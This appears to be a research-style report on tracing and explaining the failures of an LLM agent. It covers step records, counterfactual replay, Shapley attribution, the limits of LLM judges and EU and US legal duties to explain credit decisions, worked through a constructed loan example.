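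Research on reinforcement learning offers a way to include time in the value function. Daniel Beechey, Thomas Smith and Özgür Şimşek (2023) proposed measuring how much an agent's expected total reward changes when it can't see a given feature of its situation. For Pong, this would estimate how many points the agent gains from seeing the ball's speed, whereas a surrogate tree describes which move the agent makes. This measure still describes expected performance from a given state, so it doesn't identify the move that lost a particular game.

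### What to record at each step

A step-level explanation should give the reason the agent took one action rather than another at that point. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that attributions for single steps can help only if they come with the available actions and the state that influenced the choice. For example, "The agent called the risk model" explains little unless the reader knows that the agent could also have asked the applicant about the old loan.

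Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, adds the exact text that the model received, since a summary isn't enough to run the step again. For the loan agent's call to the risk model, the record could look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Available actions | Call the risk model, reread a document, ask the applicant, pass the case to a person |
| Text the model received | Instructions, tool descriptions and all earlier messages, word for word |
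| State | Debt burden of 45 percent, taken from page 2 of the statements |
| Action | Risk model called with 45 percent, two missed payments and eight months in the job |
| Tool output | Score of 0.70 |
| Settings | Model version, randomness setting and random seed, if there is one |

The record should also include the agent's written reasoning, treated as a claim to check against its actions. If the agent wrote that it would verify the debt but the next entry is a call to the risk model, a reader can see the mismatch.

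A reviewer could see the misreading in this record but couldn't tell whether it changed the decision, because the agent might have declined the applicant anyway.

### Replaying a run from the middle

**Replay** tests this by restoring the agent to the moment before a step, changing something and letting it continue. The reviewer could replace 45 with 25 before the call to the risk model and run the remaining steps 20 times. For comparison, she should also run them 20 times with 45 left in place. If the agent declines once with 25 and 19 times with 45, the wrong figure explains nearly all of the decision.

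In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged goods. A second model read each failed run and replaced one action. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. When Canale and Soulis restarted the agents at random steps with the original action, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. Without the comparison with the original action, a useless diagnosis would have got credit for these successes.

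Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one run, the agent had calculated a customer's compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Several models rewrote the email, and the agent succeeded in five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, which reduced the successes from three of five to none.

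Canale and Soulis point out that a successful repair doesn't have to address the original cause. A last-minute instruction to reread the bank statements might correct the loan decision without explaining why the agent misread them.

Changing one step can also mislead when a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, as in a simulated run Shah describes. Judging by the numbers, each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the agent repeats it. The failure rate is 1 if the agent keeps both errors, 0.30 if it repeats only one step, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it repeats both. Repeating either step alone therefore lowers the failure rate by 0.70. These two effects add up to 1.40, although repeating both steps lowers the rate by only 0.91.

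Shapley values solve this by treating the steps as players. A step is present if the agent's original action stays in place and absent if the agent decides again. Each of the two steps gets

½(0.30 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.30) = 0.455

and the total is 0.91. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. So far, Shah has validated the method only on simulated runs of this kind, where the right answer is known in advance.

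Shah also argues against the caching that Naudot and colleagues recommend, because reusing one stored result for each coalition shrinks the spread between repeated estimates and makes the analyst too confident. Caching is useful for making the attributions add up, but fresh runs are better for measuring how uncertain they are.

The same approach extends to groups of agents. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats each agent's action at each time step as a player. With four agents and five time steps, 1,000 samples usually gave estimates almost identical to the exact values. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids replay by using a language model to infer which contributions depended on which others. This takes much less computation, but the attributions are only as accurate as the model's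 inferences.

### Do judges find the step that mattered?

It would be convenient if a language model could simply read the record and name the decisive step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this on programming tasks. They restarted failed runs from many points and measured the agent's chance of success from each:

V(hₜ) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the history hₜ after step t

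Suppose the loan agent would reach the right decision in 90 percent of continuations before it reads the statements, 15 percent after it misreads them and writes down 45, and 10 percent after it calls the risk model. The largest drop comes at the misreading, so that is the decisive step. Measuring one such curve of success rates took 331 continuations on average.

Four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, named the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. Only 7 of their 188 answers identified the decisive step. For 66 percent of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all. A human annotator did little better by this measure, since the chance of success didn't fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Two of the models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

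These results are somewhat uncertain. Shen and colleagues usually measured the chance of success on each side of a named step with 16 continuations, so they could easily have missed a drop of 10 percentage points. They also confirmed the exact location of the largest drop with more continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs. Still, restarting at the point their measurements suggested raised the estimated success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a step named by a judge didn't help.

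This weakens the case for relying on the GPT-5 judge in Chaduvula and colleagues' study to explain individual runs. The faults it flagged may be real, but nobody replayed the runs to check whether they caused the failures.

Other methods agree with labels more often than a plain judge does. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that a structured method found the labelled step in 28 to 31 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 4 percent for a judge that read the whole record at once. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses attention patterns to trace later errors back to earlier steps. But if the labels often mark harmless steps, a method can get better at matching them without finding more of the actual causes.

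Labels also allow shortcuts, such as always naming the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that this was correct 67 to 96 percent of the time on its datasets. The paper also used replay to check 596 failures on TAU-bench, and 66 of them (11.1 percent) had a verifiable decisive step. The share was nearly 40 percent for airline tasks and about 2 percent for retail tasks. In most of the other failures, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task.

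Naagarajan and Streif define the decisive step as the first change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer achieve the goal. By this definition, the loan agent's decisive step might be sending the letter, because it could have corrected the debt figure until then. By Shen and colleagues' definition, the decisive step is the misreading, because the agent rarely recovers from it. Developers should look at the misreading if they want to prevent the error, or at the letter if they want to add a final check. An explanation that names a decisive step should therefore include the definition used.

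### Checking the replay itself

A replay is good evidence only if the restored agent is in the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored them and continued with a fixed series of actions. By a standard check, the restored copies were identical to the originals. But 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original run when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

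The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the tool failures. The original run had already used part of the sequence, while each copy started again from the beginning. The copies always agreed with each other, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the problem. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 runs matched the original.

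The final result was the same in every case because the fixed actions included retries, and the test didn't involve a language model. It is therefore unclear how often such differences would change a real agent's decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp still recommend that every study report how often an unchanged replay matches the original run. They found no such figure for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed. Shen and colleagues did check each replayed step against the record, and reproduced 70 of 94 runs (74 percent). They excluded the others, so their findings may not apply to runs with less predictable tools.

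When a lender rents its language model over the internet, a reviewer often can't replay a run exactly, because the provider's system can return different text for the same input even with the randomness setting at zero. The reviewer then has to replay the run many times with and without the change and compare how often the agent declines, as in the example with 20 runs each.

She also can't assume that later steps of the two versions correspond. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) blocked a web-navigation agent's first action. At the next step, the original and changed runs chose the same action only 28 percent of the time. Comparing attention maps from step 3 of both runs would mean comparing different pages, but she can still compare the final decisions.

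Replay also requires tools that are safe to run repeatedly. Testing the loan agent mustn't send the applicant 40 letters or register 40 credit checks. Shah's demonstrations and ReplayRCA use simulated tools for this reason. A lender could reuse recorded tool outputs from the original run, but only while the agent makes the same calls. If the corrected debt figure leads the agent to request a document it didn't request before, the lender has no recorded output to return and needs a realistic simulation or a person to supply one.

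## What regulators, operators and affected people ask for

A developer can replay the declined loan application and find that the misread bank statement caused the refusal. The applicant can't do this and a bank examiner usually won't, so both depend on what the lender tells them. Laws and supervisory guidelines partly determine what the lender tells them, but none of these laws prescribes SHAP, attention maps or surrogates. The lender has to work out which method, if any, satisfies each request.

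### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing.

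The court ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used, however complex the calculation was. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court added that telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough.

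The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the national court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at the real one. The remark about different data means rerunning the model with changed inputs, which a SHAP value can't replace.

An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding 12 months, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice instead ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A lender may therefore need both a short explanation for the applicant and a full technical file for the authorities. An applicant whose debt burden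 the agent misread would need a different part of the same article, which gives people the right to check that their data are correct.

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, although the court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which takes effect on 20 November 2026, applies more broadly, to any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, as Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. The consumer can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review. Because this is a directive, she relies on the national law that implements it.

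Górski notes that the directive doesn't define "logic", which could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. Courts have also disagreed about the similar wording in the GDPR. An Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights it applied across all cases, while an adviser to the Court of Justice thought people should also get the reasons for their own result. The 2025 judgment seems closer to the adviser's view.

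The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Under Article 13, the supplier must make such a system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret and override its output and can stop the system. Neither article applies yet. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

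Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk system's output a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is less clear whether this right applies as of December 2026. On a plain reading it does, because its original start date was 2 August 2026 and the postponement covers only sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in a different chapter. However, the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet.

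This uncertainty matters less for consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski argues that Article 18(8) provides it for consumer credit. Article 86 could still help a self-employed person who borrows for her business if an employee of the lender makes the final decision. The directive doesn't cover business loans, and the GDPR right might not apply if the employee doesn't rely heavily on the score.

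### American and Canadian rules

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that declines an application to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A statement that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't specific enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the system scored, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

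The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. A lender can pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. For a scorecard that adds up points, these are the factors with the most unfavourable SHAP values under marginal sampling, with the chosen comparison group as background data. American law therefore partly settles which background data to use, a choice that Shapley's axioms leave open.

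The two comparisons can produce different letters. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for her debts and 12 for her time in the job. If all applicants average 30 points for debts and 25 for time in the job, she is 20 points short on debts and 13 on the job, so the letter lists debts first. If applicants who only just passed average 18 and 22, she is 8 points short on debts and 10 on the job, so the letter lists the job first. The commentary also accepts any method that produces substantially similar results. It is unclear how this test applies to a model with many interactions, because such a model has no separate points for each factor.

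The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that lenders can't avoid giving reasons by arguing that their model is too complex. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the bureau withdrew these circulars on 12 May 2025, but the legal duty to give reasons remained. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will also require explanations of consequential decisions.

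Bank examiners work mainly from guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or other harm from a wrong or misused model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, September 2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper, reviews this guidance. The American documents it covers are joint guidance from 2011 and a 2021 handbook that includes AI. Under the 2011 guidance, staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the results don't make sense. For a vendor's model, the bank may have to rely more on changing the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. The agencies can revise such guidance without new legislation, so a bank should check the current version.

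Guideline E-23 from Canada's federal bank supervisor covers AI models. In a 2023 draft, the supervisor expected the people who validate a model to make sure relevant stakeholders can understand it. The final version, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027, so banks such as TD are still preparing for it.

### What supervisors say about SHAP and surrogates

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues name SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations as ways to explain a model after the fact. Their list of these techniques includes neither global surrogates nor attention maps, though they mention decision trees as models that people can read directly. They warn that explanations may be inaccurate, change drastically after small changes in the data, fail to hold for other cases, or seem plausible but mislead. There is also no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. These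 views are their own and don't bind any supervisor.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives the clearest support for Shapley values. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, its 2025 guidance suggests that supervisors could allow complex AI systems, provided insurers also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limitations. If the risks are high or the tools are too limited, insurers could consider a simpler model.

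The association is less careful in its example of a SHAP explanation for customers. It attributes an insurance premium to driving history ("40% impact"), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). The percentages mean little unless the customer knows which average premium they are measured against. They also stop making sense when some features raise the prediction and others lower it. If debts add 0.70 to a risk score and a long job history subtracts 0.20, the net change is 0.50, and debts have an "impact" of 140 percent.

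A 2024 survey by British regulators found that SHAP and feature importance were the most widely used explanation methods among the financial firms that responded. About half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. In the same year, Singapore's supervisor observed a general lack of established methods for explaining the output of generative AI. A lender that follows supervisors' advice on SHAP may therefore be able to explain its risk model reasonably well, but not how its language model processed the loan file.

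Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also propose that supervisors allow some models that fall slightly short of explainability standards if they clearly perform much better than simpler ones. In return, banks would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic cut-offs that stop the model in extreme situations. This compromise is reasonable when the risk falls on the bank, and supervisors can also limit that risk through capital rules. It doesn't work for a rejected applicant, because the Court of Justice ruled that complexity doesn't release a company from its duty to explain.

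### The legal case against technical explanations

Górski argues that technical explanations alone can't satisfy a consumer's right to an explanation. He distinguishes how someone arrives at a decision from how they justify it. A judge justifies a judgment by setting out the facts and the law and connecting them with an argument; nobody expects a record of her brain activity or mood. If she relies on an expert, she can't just write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank using a credit score should meet the same standard, and that a list of weights without such a justification is a "regulatory fiction".

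Part of his evidence comes from studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of texts with passages highlighted by SHAP, LIME or similar methods. Loan applicants reading a short letter are in a different situation. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and Ruggieri, 2025) provides closer evidence. Legal experts in that study assessed explanations in a credit case and found them hard to understand and lacking information.

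Other legal scholars see a wider mismatch. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from several areas of European law. They concluded that each area needs different properties and that current methods fall short, especially on correctness and on estimates of their own uncertainty. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber followed this with a 2026 review of what its title calls the "law-XAI translation gap". *An Uninterpretable Right* goes further, arguing that explanation rights are a reassuring but misleading response to a deep difference between legal and machine reasoning.

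Górski is right that an applicant needs reasons she can use, but she also needs technical evidence that those reasons are the real ones. A judge's reasons matter partly because a higher court can overturn the judgment if they are wrong. If a lender's software declines someone because of a score, and an employee then writes a persuasive letter citing the lending policy, the letter may be plausible but unfaithful, because it doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied". Górski suggests that language models could draft these justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules. This would make it even more important to check every stated reason against the model that made the decision.

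*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every explanation come with a plain statement of where it holds, so that technical explanations can be used as partial evidence. Its sample card is for an applicant who was refused a loan by a decision tree trained on old German credit data. The advice on it is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks, which works only if her savings stay above that amount and she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might.

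The condition about the checking account is strange, and without the card the applicant and the bank might both have missed it. Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual explanation gives reliable information about a model if the result holds over a range of values. The explanation gives no reliable information if the result holds neither around the suggested change nor for similar applicants.

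The SHAP card is aimed at a doctor. It covers a patient and the 50 most similar people in the data. For each of them, the software varies one feature, such as age, and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the range of these changes next to the SHAP values. If the range is wide, the doctor knows she can't use the SHAP plot to predict the effect of a different age.

Günther and colleagues suggest that suppliers could provide such cards under Article 13 and that lenders could use them to write explanations under Article 86. They haven't yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

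### Matching methods to requests

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well properties such as faithfulness and robustness match the Act's requirements. This can help a lender choose a method, but the right choice also depends on who is asking and why:

| Request | What answers it | What must accompany it | What it leaves unanswered |
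|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one refusal | SHAP values for the risk model, with marginal sampling | The values used, the background group and a rerun to test each reason | Whether the values were correct |
| What change would have altered the result | Reruns of the model with changed inputs | The range over which the answer holds | Whether the lender will use the same model next time |
| Overall logic for an examiner | A surrogate tree and average SHAP values | Fidelity for each outcome and each leaf | Whether the model predicts defaults well |
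| Live oversight by an operator | A record of each step, with the source of each figure | Time and authority to correct or stop the agent | Whether the applicant would repay |

None of the three methods shows what change would have altered the result, although that is the question the Court of Justice specifically mentions.

In the experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, SHAP charts made reviewers more confident but no more accurate, so showing them to operators during live oversight is weak evidence that a lender meets Article 14. The agent could instead pause before sending a refusal and show the operator each figure next to the line of the document it came from. If the lender has access to the language model's weights, a calibrated attention map can help identify which lines to show. With a closed model, the agent can cite the page, and ordinary software can check that the figures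 appear there.

This would help an operator notice that the 45 percent includes payments on a loan with no remaining balance, but not if she had only a few seconds per file. An automatic cut-off can catch problems she is unlikely to notice in single cases. For example, the software could stop the agent if the share of declined applications doubled from 6 to 12 percent within a day.

### A draft notice for the applicant

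The applicant in the constructed example had a score of 0.70, against an average of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.50. Suppose her monthly income is €2,000 and the agent recorded debt payments of €900, or 45 percent. Her SHAP values are 0.30 for debt, 0.14 for missed payments and 0.06 for time in the job. The lender also reran the risk model with changed inputs:

| Change, with everything else the same | Score | Result |
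|---|---|---|
| Debt payments of 33 percent of income | 0.49 | Approve |
| No missed payments | 0.53 | Decline |
| Two years in the job | 0.61 | Decline |
| No missed payments and two years in the job | 0.41 | Approve |

A notice for a consumer in the EU could then look like this:

| Text of the notice | What supplied it |
|---|---|
| We have declined your application. Our software read your documents, calculated a risk score and made the decision without an employee. | System documentation |
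| Your score was 0.70. We decline applications with a score of 0.50 or more. | Risk model and the agent's instructions |
| We used these figures: debt payments of €900 a month, including €400 for a car loan; income of €2,000 a month; two missed payments in two years; eight months in your job. | Step record, with an attention map to find the car loan in the statements and a removal test to confirm it |
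| Compared with our average applicant, your debt payments raised your score the most, followed by your missed payments. | SHAP values |
| We would have approved your application with debt payments of €660 a month or less and no other changes. Without the missed payments alone, we would still have declined it. | Reruns of the risk model |
| This applies to our current model. A lower income or another missed payment could change the result. | Further reruns with nearby values |
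| If a figure is wrong, please send us proof. You can also ask an employee to explain the decision, tell us your view and request a review. | Legal requirements |

The surrogate, a three-rule tree, cannot explain this decision. It approves everyone with fewer than three missed payments, so it would have predicted an approval for this applicant.

The list of figures is the most useful line for the applicant because it includes €400 for a car loan that she repaid before she applied. She sends the lender a letter from the car finance company. The lender runs the risk model again without the €400 and approves the loan. From the SHAP reasons alone, she might have assumed that the lender meant her remaining debts.

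An American notice could be shorter, because Regulation B requires the principal reasons and some standard information about the applicant's rights, but not the reruns. The lender should do them anyway, because they show whether the stated reasons affect the score. Here, removing the missed payments lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.53, so they are a real reason even though removing them alone wouldn't change the decision.

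### A one-page summary for an examiner

An examiner wants to know how the system treats applicants in general. The AI Act's Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, includes the system's general logic. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) describes the draft version of this annex as a requirement for global explanations. For the loan agent, a summary could contain the following, again with invented numbers:

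| Item | Finding | What supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The agent extracts three figures, a risk model scores them, and the agent declines at 0.50 or above | System documentation |
| Decisions reviewed | 10,000, including 600 declines | Decision log |
| Most important inputs | Debt burden (average effect 0.06), missed payments (0.04), time in job (0.01) | Average size of SHAP values |
| Approximate rule | Decline with three or more missed payments and a loan above 0.4 times annual income | Surrogate tree |
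| Fit of the rule | Matches 96 percent of all decisions but only 58 percent of declines; always predicting "approve" would match 94 percent | Comparison of the tree with the agent |
| Reading errors | Wrong debt figure in 6 of 200 files | Manual check of step records against documents |
| Accuracy of the risk model | See separate validation report | Repayment data |

The examiner should notice that the approximate rule uses the ratio of loan size to income, which isn't one of the risk model's three inputs. This ratio probably stands in for the debt burden, since people who ask for large loans may also have larger debts. The tree describes a pattern in the agent's decisions, so the lender shouldn't present it as the agent's rule. The lender should also test how well the tree matches the agent's decisions on new applications.

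The summary doesn't include attention maps because each map covers only one file. The lender could report how often a calibrated map pointed to the right line in the 200 files, but the error rate itself is more informative.

With 6 errors in 200 files, the true error rate could plausibly be about 1 to 6 percent, or roughly 110 to 640 of the 10,000 applications. Not every error changes a decision, so an examiner could ask the lender to check the debt figures for all 600 declined applicants, starting with the 160 who had fewer than three missed payments, and to rerun the risk model wherever a figure was wrong.
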